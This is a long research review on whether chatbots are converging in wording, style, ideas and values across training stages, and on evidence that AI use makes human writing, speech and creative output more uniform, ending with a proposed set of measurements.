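Suppose people use a construction 4 times per 1,000 words on average, while model A uses it 10 times and model B 11 times. If each model's rate varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier will correctly identify which model wrote a text 69% of the time. If the standard deviation is only 0.25, it will be right 98% of the time. The average differences between the two models, and between the models and people, are the same in both cases, but the models are easier to tell apart when each is more consistent. The growing repetitiveness that Qiu and colleagues found could therefore make newer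 models easier to tell apart even if the average difference between them stays the same.

A classifier can also combine many small differences. If two models differ by half a standard deviation on one habit, a classifier using only that habit identifies the source 60% of the time. With 25 such habits, if they are independent, it does so 89% of the time. A reader who doesn't keep track of 25 habits might notice no difference.

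*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an experiment in which Reinhart and colleagues asked models to continue passages written by people. Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as "killing all on board", two to five times as often as people did. They also used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "improvement", 1.5 to 2 times as often. However, a classifier using 66 features of grammar and style could identify which of six models, or a person, had written a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% by guessing.

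Edits give more direct evidence that models shift writing in a common direction, because every model starts from the same human text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models' edits all moved essays the same way, into a region of the embedding space that no human-written essay had occupied. Position in that space reflects meaning as well as style, so the edits changed more than form. The edited essays also contained about twice as much positive and negative emotional language.

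Studies of creative writing and reviews give weaker evidence of the same kind. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites work by O'Sullivan, which found that human stories and models' imitations fall into separate groups when compared by how often they use common words. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating particular people. On a two-dimensional map, each model's reviews formed their own cluster, and four of the clusters were far from the human one. Such maps can misrepresent distance, so this is better evidence that the models differ from one another than that they differ from people.

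Some models fall within the human range. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) applied the same detailed grammar as Gude and colleagues and found that journalists differed more from one another than from any of the 2023 base models, which wrote like an average journalist. Reinhart and colleagues likewise found that Llama's base models imitated human writing better than the versions trained to follow instructions.

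## Comparisons of training stages

Chatbots could become alike for at least four reasons, each of which would produce a different pattern of similarity. Companies collect pretraining text from many of the same websites. They fine-tune on similar example conversations. They train models towards replies that raters like, and raters may have similar tastes everywhere. They also train models on text that other companies' models wrote, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because the web now contains so much of it.

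| Cause | Where similarity should be strongest | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping web data | facts, common mistakes, stock examples | already in the base models |
| Similar example conversations | layout, tone, refusals and other standard answers | after supervised fine-tuning |
| Preference optimization | whatever raters reward, such as conventional ideas or caution | between supervised fine-tuning and the preference-trained version |
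| Training on other models' output | any level, including the other model's wording | at whichever stage the company adds that output |

The causes are hard to separate, partly because other models often write the example conversations. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco also name similar model architectures as a cause, and Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture had more wrong answers in common.

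### Repetition with and without convergence

Most experiments on training stages measure only how much one model repeats itself. A stage can increase that repetition without making different models more alike, as preference optimization shows. This kind of training usually rewards replies that raters like and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The best compromise between the two is:

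new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(reward / β)

Here β sets how strong the penalty is. Suppose two replies are equally good in the raters' view, but they slightly prefer the more familiar one, so that the reward equals β times the logarithm of the old probability. The new probability is then proportional to the square of the old one. Squaring has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, so a model that chose "river" over "thief" 80% of the time would now do so 94% of the time.

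The effect on two models depends on their starting preferences and on whether raters reward each model's favourite answer or the same answer in both models. The table shows how often their answers would match. In the last column, the reward multiplies the odds of "river" relative to "thief" by 16.

| Starting preferences | Before training | Each model's own favourite rewarded | "River" rewarded in both |
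|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose "river" 80% of the time | 68% | 89% | 97% |
| One chooses "river" 80% of the time, the other "thief" | 32% | 11% | 79% |

When the reward strengthens each model's own favourite, both models become more repetitive, but they become more alike only if they already had the same favourite. A shared reward can make models more alike even if they started with different favourites. In the bottom right case, the second model switches from 80% "thief" to 80% "river", so it converges with the first without becoming more repetitive.

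### Favourites in base models

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that pretraining creates the similarity and later stages reveal or strengthen it. After each stage of chat training, they collected 50 answers to each of the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts from two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of Tülu 3. The table gives the average embedding similarity between answers from the same model. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

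| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that most of the similarity is present after supervised fine-tuning. That describes OLMo better than Tülu, whose scores rose by almost 0.1 during preference optimization. Tülu's first scores are also close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas, although that baseline came from other models. However, the prompts with the most uniform answers after one stage nearly always had the most uniform answers after the next (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99), as one would expect if later training strengthens existing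 tendencies.

To test whether fine-tuning creates those tendencies, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the format for answers such as "Time is a …", but none was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). For most topics, one comparison was still clearly the most common. The model most often called time a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. On average across the five topics, the most common comparison made up 39% of the answers.

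They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the extra metaphor was the model's existing favourite, its share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%, but when it was the model's sixth choice, its share reached only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors had no effect. After training on an example that called time a sandwich, the model never repeated the comparison and still compared time to a river in 48% of answers.

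In a follow-up by Fortier and colleagues, the model learned the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is therefore too strong. Seven copies are less than 1% of the examples, so a metaphor that recurs in a company's fine-tuning data could become one that its model uses often.

They also tested three base models directly. The answers to a plain request to complete a metaphor varied widely, but they became much more uniform when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, which imitates the start of a chatbot's reply. The table shows each model's most common comparison with that opening.

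| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

This part of the study compares different models, and its results only partly support a common origin in pretraining. All three models favoured the same comparisons for doubt and language. For time, the percentages imply that OLMo's answers would match Qwen's in at least 65% of cases but Llama's in at most 24%.

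OLMo's preference for the thief also seems to disappear during chat training. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor for time from each of the four OLMo and Tülu models at each of three stages, and all twelve use the river. Tülu is built on Llama, whose base model already favoured the river. If these answers are typical, chat training gave OLMo the same favourite metaphor as Llama and so made the two families more alike. The evidence is weak because the requests were worded differently and the paper prints only one answer per model and stage.

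The base models' favourites also depended on the prompt. When Fortier and colleagues gave Llama three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of its metaphors for time were about a river. With three less conventional examples, the share fell to 27%. Examples about nature led to more comparisons with seeds, mist and fog.

These favourite comparisons may not come from human writing either. Recent pretraining text contains chatbot replies, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining text contained more of them. Their preliminary check found that a comparison's frequency in pretraining text does not by itself predict whether a model will favour it.

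### The stage at which variety falls

Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback reduces the variety of a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, show that when this loss occurs varies with the training data. They compared three lines of Olmo 3 models that start from the same base model. Think models reason before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models go straight to training with rewards, without supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization.

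Each model gave 16 answers to every request in 15 sets of tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's variety, measured by embeddings, each stage removed or restored.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Training with rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

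Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's sudden loss to its narrow source of examples. Just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million examples used to fine-tune it, while Instruct's examples came from a broader mix that included several GPT models. But the researchers did not vary the number of sources alone. Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its −38 reflects a partial recovery from −62. Both lines ended with about a third of the original variety, which suggests that the data affected the timing of the loss more than its final size.

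*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on the model and the data. Some models gave more varied answers than the target, and fine-tuning could correct either too much or too little variety.

The Olmo models lost diversity mainly in content, so a user who asked again would often get the same idea in new words. When the models wrote stories, embedding diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished Think model, while a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

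Part of this loss of variety is an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and Think 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the lost variety on mathematics tasks was still missing. For instructions with checkable requirements, 83% was still missing, but on one of the coding tests it was less than 10%. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems.

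Contested topics, where variety matters more, were among the worst affected. Think lost 78% of its embedding diversity on a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects. But its answers often contradicted one another, more so than Instruct's. The lower embedding score therefore doesn't show that Think had settled on one opinion, although the contradictions could be incoherence instead of a range of views.

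These figures all measure repetition within models from one family, so they don't show whether Olmo became more like Claude or Gemini. Models from two companies might converge if both companies fine-tuned on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If each company used a different narrow source, their models could become just as repetitive but less like each other.

### What preference optimization adds

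According to research summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, human raters tend to prefer replies to which base models assign a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This bias could make models more conventional, and a reward that matched people's ratings perfectly would still carry it. If AI raters developed the same bias during training, each generation could pass a stronger version to the next. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that chat training makes a model's writing more predictable while barely changing its preference for predictable writing when it judges replies.

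Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested the effect on concepts instead of whole answers. They used five pairs of small models. In each pair, one version had been through preference optimization and the other had not. In one test, they simulated 150 people with each model, for example by assigning different ages, jobs and home towns. Each simulated person chose a colour twice for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation".

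The score is the distance between different people's choices minus the distance between one person's two choices, divided by √2. If one person's two colours for "optimism" differ by 10 units and different people's colours differ by 30, the score is 20/√2, or 14.1. If both distances are 20, the score is 0, because people differ from one another no more than each person differs from themselves. The subtraction prevents random answers from counting as different points of view.

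Real people scored 15.8 on average, and every model scored well below that. Preference optimization lowered the score by about 0.5, so most of the gap between models and people existed before that stage. In another test, the models judged questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a group holds more than one concept of the same thing. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference optimization lowered it by about 0.08 in the models. The Gemma pair was an exception in some conditions. All the models are older and have 7 billion parameters. Each group of simulated people came from one model, so this is again evidence about variety within models.

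Preference optimization can also make copies of a model more alike in their mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked copies of the same model to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. During preference optimization, the correlation between the copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for Tülu 3 8B and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

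Such a rise can occur simply because a model answers more consistently. If a model misses half the questions 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.36. If those rates become 95% and 5%, the correlation rises to 0.81, although the model is still wrong half the time overall. A different model with its own weak spots would be no more likely to share those errors than before. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between finished models from four families, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. They did not measure the correlation between families before preference optimization, so their results can't show whether it rose.

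Qiu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 became more alike in content during preference optimization. The two models' preferences may not have moved closer together, though, because Fortier and colleagues found that each model family also became more repetitive at that stage. Separating the two effects would require comparing the change in similarity between the models with the change within each, using the same embeddings.

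### Shared web data

Pretraining sets overlap, at least for older models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reviews companies' published descriptions of their training data. Early GPT, Llama and PaLM models all used Wikipedia, collections of books and parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Companies have disclosed much less since 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much the data for current chatbots overlap.

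Measuring how much models' pretraining data overlaps also doesn't show how much similarity the overlap causes. A direct test would be to pretrain several models on sets of text that overlap to different degrees, give them the same chat training and compare their answers. Shared data could explain why the base models share a preference for calling doubt a shadow, but so could chatbot text in each pretraining set.

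### Models trained on other models' output

Vu and colleagues also tested what happens when models learn from one another. They took three copies of OPT-350m, a small model from Meta, and specialized one in school mathematics and the other two in different sets of science questions. Over 15 rounds, they retrained each copy on a mixture of its own data, shared public text and text that all three had generated. When generated text made up half the mixture, the copies came to perform about equally well on each task, as the weaker ones improved to match the specialist.

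This is convergence in ability, which can be useful, and two models with equal scores may still give different answers. Convergence also need not be complete. In a simplified example, model A would choose the river 40% of the time if trained only on its own data, and model B would choose it 80% of the time. If half of each model's training text instead comes from their pooled output, which uses the river 60% of the time, A moves to 50% and B to 70%, which halves the gap between them. The pool's average is still 60%, so further rounds change nothing as long as each company keeps reusing its own data.

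In a simulation for *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Hodel and West divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a tiny model, then retrained the copies on their pooled output for ten rounds. A single model predicted real Wikipedia text better than the groups did if retraining stopped after two or three rounds, depending on the type of model. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best on average. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text barely changed the best number of models.

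The result suggests that differences between models can slow the loss of quality when models learn from generated text. It doesn't show that real chatbots are converging. Hodel and West chose how many models each group contained and measured how well the models predicted text, not how similar their answers became. Unlike commercial chatbots, the models in their main experiment had only about 125 million parameters and learned almost entirely from generated text.

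*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) tested whether a model that writes most of the web's generated text would pull other models towards its style. Eight base models from six organisations learned from a shared pool of their own output. Increasing the share written by one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, never brought the others closer to Phi-2's text than equal shares did. Even when Phi-2 wrote nine tenths of the pool, it mainly slowed the changes in the other models.

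Deliberate training on one chatbot's answers has a much clearer effect. In the classifier tests by Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations made their writing hard to tell apart. This is direct evidence that such training can make models converge, and it suggests that the fine-tuning examples affected style more than the base model did. Fortier and colleagues found a stronger influence from the base model on the choice of metaphor, but they used far fewer examples. An experiment could test whether ideas and style have different origins by varying both the base model and the source of the examples, then measuring ideas and style separately.

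## Changes in human writing and speech

People learn from chatbots' output too. They borrow ideas from chatbots, pick up words that chatbots use often, and let chatbots edit their drafts. Any of these habits could make human writing more uniform, though editing mainly affects form, while borrowed ideas affect content.

### Writing before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. About 778,000 of them come from three sources with texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022: stories on Reddit, local news articles on the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers.

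The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures such as variety of vocabulary and distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated how much the scores varied each month. A low variance means the texts are about equally complex, not that they use the same words or make the same points.

To estimate how many texts came from AI, the researchers used a detector that flags text that a language model can predict unusually well. They then tested whether past AI use helped predict the variance in later months.

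| Source | Variance at ChatGPT's release | Variance afterwards | Did AI use predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | no significant change | fell | yes (*p* = 0.002) |
| Patch news | dropped sharply | fell (*p* = 0.049) | no (*p* = 0.11) |
| Research abstracts | no significant change | fell nearly three times as steeply as before | yes (*p* = 0.036) |

Writing became more uniform in all three places, but the evidence that chatbots caused it is mixed. The only sudden drop in variance occurred on Patch, where AI use did not predict the variance. The variance of research abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. The tests for Reddit and Patch used 20 months of past values from series of only 83 and 71 months, so neither result is very reliable. Other changes after 2022, such as in who posts stories on Reddit, could also have contributed.

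### Texts rewritten by chatbots

In a separate experiment, Sourati and colleagues had three older models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. One prompt was to rephrase the text, and another was to give it the best syntax and grammar. The table shows the change in the variance of complexity, calculated from the published figures.

| Model and prompt | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
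|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues give the range of significant reductions as 21% to 50%, although one is closer to 18%. The experiment compares the same texts before and after rewriting, so the model must have caused the change. But the experiment didn't measure how often people ask for such rewrites or how many of the edits they accept.

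The rewriting left the content largely intact. The embedding similarity between the original and the new version was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and four of the researchers rated 20 pairs as nearly identical in meaning. These results are expected when a person supplies a finished text and asks only for better wording. They provide little evidence about people who ask a chatbot what to write.

Rewriting also made it harder to infer personal traits from a text. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on speeches, essays and social media posts by people whose traits they knew, then applied the classifiers to rewritten versions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high when a classifier finds most of the right cases with few false alarms. The score for political party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for guessing. Scores fell by about 0.06 on average across the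 traits, which removed 36% to 52% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing for most traits and 85% for age.

Some of that loss may occur because the classifiers had never seen rewritten text, and a classifier trained on it might find traces of the author that these missed. The researchers also checked known links between words and traits, and several became weaker after rewriting. For example, women used more negative emotion words than men in the original texts, and the difference shrank by almost two thirds. But the researchers also counted a link as lost if it was no longer statistically significant, even when it had barely changed, as with the correlation between extraversion and pronouns, which went from 0.064 to 0.055.

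After the models rewrote the texts, classifiers more often mistook authors for older people, men or Democrats. The three models shifted texts in broadly the same directions, which is some evidence that they edited in similar ways. But Sourati and colleagues did not directly compare the models' rewrites with one another.

### Words that spread into speech

Spontaneous speech is a better test than writing of whether people have adopted chatbots' words, because written text can contain a chatbot's words that the author never learned. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies podcasts. The July 2026 revision covers 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) that passed a filter for unscripted conversation.

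The researchers first identified the words that GPT models add when they edit human writing. "Delve" ranked first, as GPT-3.5's edits of research abstracts multiplied the odds of the word appearing by about 380. To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid and whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. For example, if the control predicts "delve" in 1% of episodes and it occurs in 1.44%, its use is 44% above the control.

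| Podcasts | "Delve", 13 to 18 months after release | "Delve", last six months (to April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All subjects | +9% | −35% |

The rise in "delve" was statistically significant only in science and business podcasts, and the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a clear margin. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis using false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT.

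The later fall in the use of "delve" has two likely causes. People learned that the word was a sign of AI writing and may have begun to avoid it, and OpenAI's newer models stopped using it so often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have attracted less attention and remained more common than the control predicts.

These results show influence, but not necessarily a loss of variety. Yakura and colleagues counted how many episodes contained each word but didn't measure how similar the episodes were. Speech can become more varied when a rare word becomes more common.

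An experiment with 496 people tested whether a short chat can change someone's vocabulary. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The test came minutes after the chat, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

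This kind of learning could make people's word choices more or less alike, depending on whether they hear the same words. In a final test, participants chose the chatbot's word over its synonym 63% of the time. If both words are otherwise equally popular, two people who heard the same word would make the same choice 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). Two people who heard different words would do so 47% of the time, less than the 50% expected without a chatbot. Chatbots with different vocabularies could therefore make their users' word choices less alike.

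### Borrowed ideas

Experiments on creative work test whether chatbots make people's ideas more alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), an early and influential example, asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some wrote unaided, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

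Stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness included how publishable a story seemed. The least creative writers gained the most. But the aided stories were more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average similarity to the other stories in their group was 0.9 points higher with one idea and 0.7 points higher with five. The scores of unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so these increases are about 11% and 9% of that range.

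The stories were also more similar to GPT-4's suggestions, which helps explain why they were more alike. Every assisted writer used the same model, so the experiment can't show what would happen if half of them had used a competing model.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 such studies and found a small but significant increase in similarity among people who used AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of *d* = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the unaided group about 59% of the time. The effect is far smaller than the gap of 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations that Wenger and Kenett found between chatbots' answers and people's. The studies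 used different tasks and scales, but one would expect a smaller effect when people combine a chatbot's ideas with their own.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect varied by task. It was strongest when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker for very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A few studies also found an effect in published work or after people had stopped using AI, but de Rooij and Biskjaer consider this evidence tentative.

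The stage at which a person contributes may also matter. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) divided story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, then assigned one stage to a person and the rest to AI. The choice of stage involved a trade-off between how creative the stories were and how much they differed from one another.

People's ideas can become more alike even as their vocabulary becomes richer. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared personal statements written by 372,793 college applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but were closer to each other in meaning. Three controlled experiments produced the same pattern when people used AI. Raters judged the later essays more creative, mainly because of their richer vocabulary.

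This does not necessarily contradict the finding that chatbots make style more uniform and leave content alone, because the studies measured different things. Moon and colleagues counted the variety of words within each essay, while Sourati and colleagues measured how much complexity varied between texts. If every applicant adopts an equally rich vocabulary, variety within essays rises and variation between them falls. Sourati and colleagues found that average complexity rose while its variance shrank. The results on content may differ because their models edited finished texts, whereas applicants can also ask a chatbot what to write about.

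### Opinions

There is less evidence on opinions. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on a *Nature* feature, describes research on autocomplete tools, which suggest how to continue a sentence. When researchers secretly told the AI to favour or oppose social media, its suggestions changed what people wrote. In surveys some weeks later, the researchers still found an effect on people's views of social media and of the death penalty.

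This shows that a writing assistant can change opinions, but not that it makes them more uniform. An assistant that praises social media and one that criticises it would move their users in opposite directions. Opinions would converge only if most people used assistants with the same slant. That is possible, since the models Amayuelas and colleagues tested leaned the same way on subjects such as immigration and climate change, but their study did not test whether users adopted those views.

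Cultural differences in writing may be more vulnerable to AI's influence. 刘 also describes a comparison of Indian and American writers, in which autocomplete made the writing within each country more alike and the Indian writers' phrasing more American. Descriptions of Diwali, the festival of lights, became generic in content as well as wording, but a writer who accepts a bland description has not necessarily changed their view of the festival.

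### One dominant product

All of these effects on people can occur without chatbots resembling each other. If most people use the same chatbot, their writing can converge on its style even if other chatbots write quite differently.

Suppose people's complexity scores have a variance of 100, and rewriting by either of two chatbots reduces the variance among that chatbot's users to 64. If a share *q* of writers use the first chatbot and the chatbots' average scores differ by *d*, the variance for all writers together is:

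total variance = 64 + *q*(1 − *q*)*d*²

| Share of writers using each chatbot | Chatbots 12 points apart | Chatbots with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 100 (no change) | 64 (−36%) |
| 90% and 10% | 77 (−23%) | 64 (−36%) |
| 100% and 0% | 64 (−36%) | 64 (−36%) |

A researcher who sees only the human texts therefore can't tell whether a fall of 36% comes from everyone using one chatbot or from people using two very similar ones.

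The podcast results fit the first explanation well. Yakura and colleagues note that one model, GPT-3.5, dominated the market for about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. They measured only GPT models' preferences, so the spread of "delve" isn't evidence of whether Claude or Gemini also favoured the word. A dominant chatbot can also affect people who never use it. In the researchers' simulation of speakers who copy one another, a word favoured by one very well-connected source spread much further than one favoured by an ordinary speaker, and reached people with no direct contact with the source.

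People have since started using chatbots from more companies. This should weaken chatbots' effect on the uniformity of human writing if the chatbots differ in style and people rely on them as much as before, but it should make little difference if their styles are alike.

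## A set of measurements that separates the forms of convergence

None of the studies described so far measured all five levels on the same chatbots, so they can't show whether models that share facts also share values or a style. A single study could show this if it used separate prompts and a separate measure for each level, and compared chatbots with themselves and with people.

### A measurement for each level

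| Level | Prompts | Unit compared | Statistic | Baseline | Most likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual content | Open questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" | Single claims | Share of one answer's claims that the other also makes | Two people with reference works | The topic has only a few important facts |
| Standard answers | Requests with many acceptable answers, and borderline ones that may draw a refusal | The example chosen, or the kind of caution | Share of requests where both give the same one | Two people; for refusals, also the overlap expected from the two refusal rates | Both chatbots refuse nearly everything |
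| Values | Dilemmas with two equally sensible options | One choice | Share of dilemmas where both choose the same option | Two people | One option is simply better advice |
| Tone and layout | A fact sheet to write up | Headings, lists, length and emotional tone | Share of these features that match | Two people with the same sheet | The task itself calls for a list |
| Grammar and wording | The same fact sheet | Sentence patterns and phrases | Share of one answer's patterns and phrases that the other also uses | Two people with the same sheet | Both copy the sheet's wording |

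Open questions rarely expose shared mistakes, so researchers should also use scored questions to measure convergence on facts, and count how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. For values, they should compare the models' choices on each dilemma, because averaged value profiles can hide opposite choices.

Every statistic in the table is a match rate. Researchers can therefore calculate each one for two answers from the same chatbot (*w*), for answers from two chatbots (*b*) and for answers from two people (*h*), then combine the three:

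convergence = (*b* − *h*) / (*w* − *h*)

The result is 0 if two chatbots differ as much as two people do, and 1 if they are as alike as two answers from one chatbot. It is negative if chatbots differ more than people do. The formula resembles the N score of Qiu and colleagues, but its zero point is two people's answers to the same request instead of a random pair of answers, so a shared topic no longer counts as convergence. The ratio becomes unstable when *w* is close to *h*. It can also rise because each chatbot becomes less consistent, which lowers *w* while *b* stays the same. Researchers should therefore always publish the three rates with the ratio.

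### How much variety a request should get

A high match rate is good for some requests and bad for others. Jain and colleagues distinguish eight types of request by the kind of difference between answers that would matter to a user.

| Type of request | Example | Useful variety |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several right answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Other correct answers |
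| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | Other outcomes |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Other methods, same result |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Other solutions |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Other factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other themes, genres or structures |
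| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Other views |

Researchers should report each type separately, because an average over all eight depends heavily on the mix of requests. For example, if two chatbots always agree on arithmetic and agree on gifts 40% of the time, their overall match rate is 70% when half the requests are arithmetic and 88% when four fifths are.

The type of request also affects how well an AI model can judge whether two answers differ. Jain and colleagues told three models the type of each request and compared their verdicts with people's on 105 pairs of answers. The models' correlations with people were 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings. But on creative writing, two of the three models did slightly worse than embeddings, and people agreed with each other less often, so creative requests still need human judges.

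For requests with many valid answers, Kirsten and colleagues recommend measuring the variety users get by default separately from the variety they can get by asking for it. Researchers would need to ask each chatbot for one idea at a time to measure the narrow range most users get, and for, say, ten ideas at once to measure the range it can produce.

### Leaving out failed answers

A chatbot that writes nonsense will match nobody, and a similarity score will count that as variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only answers that are both good and different:

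effective diversity = number of different valid answers / number of answers

Suppose a base model gives ten different answers, of which two are usable, while a chat-trained model gives nine usable answers out of ten that contain five different ideas. The chat-trained model has the higher effective diversity, 0.5 compared with 0.2, even though the base model's answers look more varied.

Shypula and colleagues tested this with 108 open-ended programming tasks, for which a computer can check both conditions. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned a result for every test input. Two programs counted as different if any of their results differed. After preference optimization, models were often less varied by the usual measures, but their effective diversity was higher than that of base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning. They produced more valid programs,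 which outweighed the lower variety among those programs.

To compare chatbots, researchers should remove failed answers before calculating any match rate, and publish how many they removed. The standard for keeping an answer should be low, for example that it is coherent and addresses the request. A strict judge that prefers conventional answers could make chatbots look more alike by removing unusual ones. Researchers also have to apply the same standard to the human answers.

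### Rewriting every answer in one style

The separate measurements don't show how much of a whole-answer similarity score comes from content and how much from form. One way to control for form is to have a language model rewrite every answer in the same neutral style, with plain sentences and no headings, greetings or closing offers. The model must keep every claim, doubt, refusal and recommendation, since those are content. If two chatbots' answers are still more alike than two people's after the rewriting, the remaining difference in similarity should come from content.

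Asking the chatbots themselves to write plainly still leaves their answers distinguishable. When Sun and colleagues told four models to use plain text without formatting, a classifier still identified the source of 91.4% of answers, down from 96.3%. Limiting answers to 100 words reduced its accuracy only to 93.0%.

Paraphrasing the answers with another model can leave the order of the points and the amount of detail unchanged, and both are partly matters of form. A stricter control breaks each answer into single claims and shuffles them.

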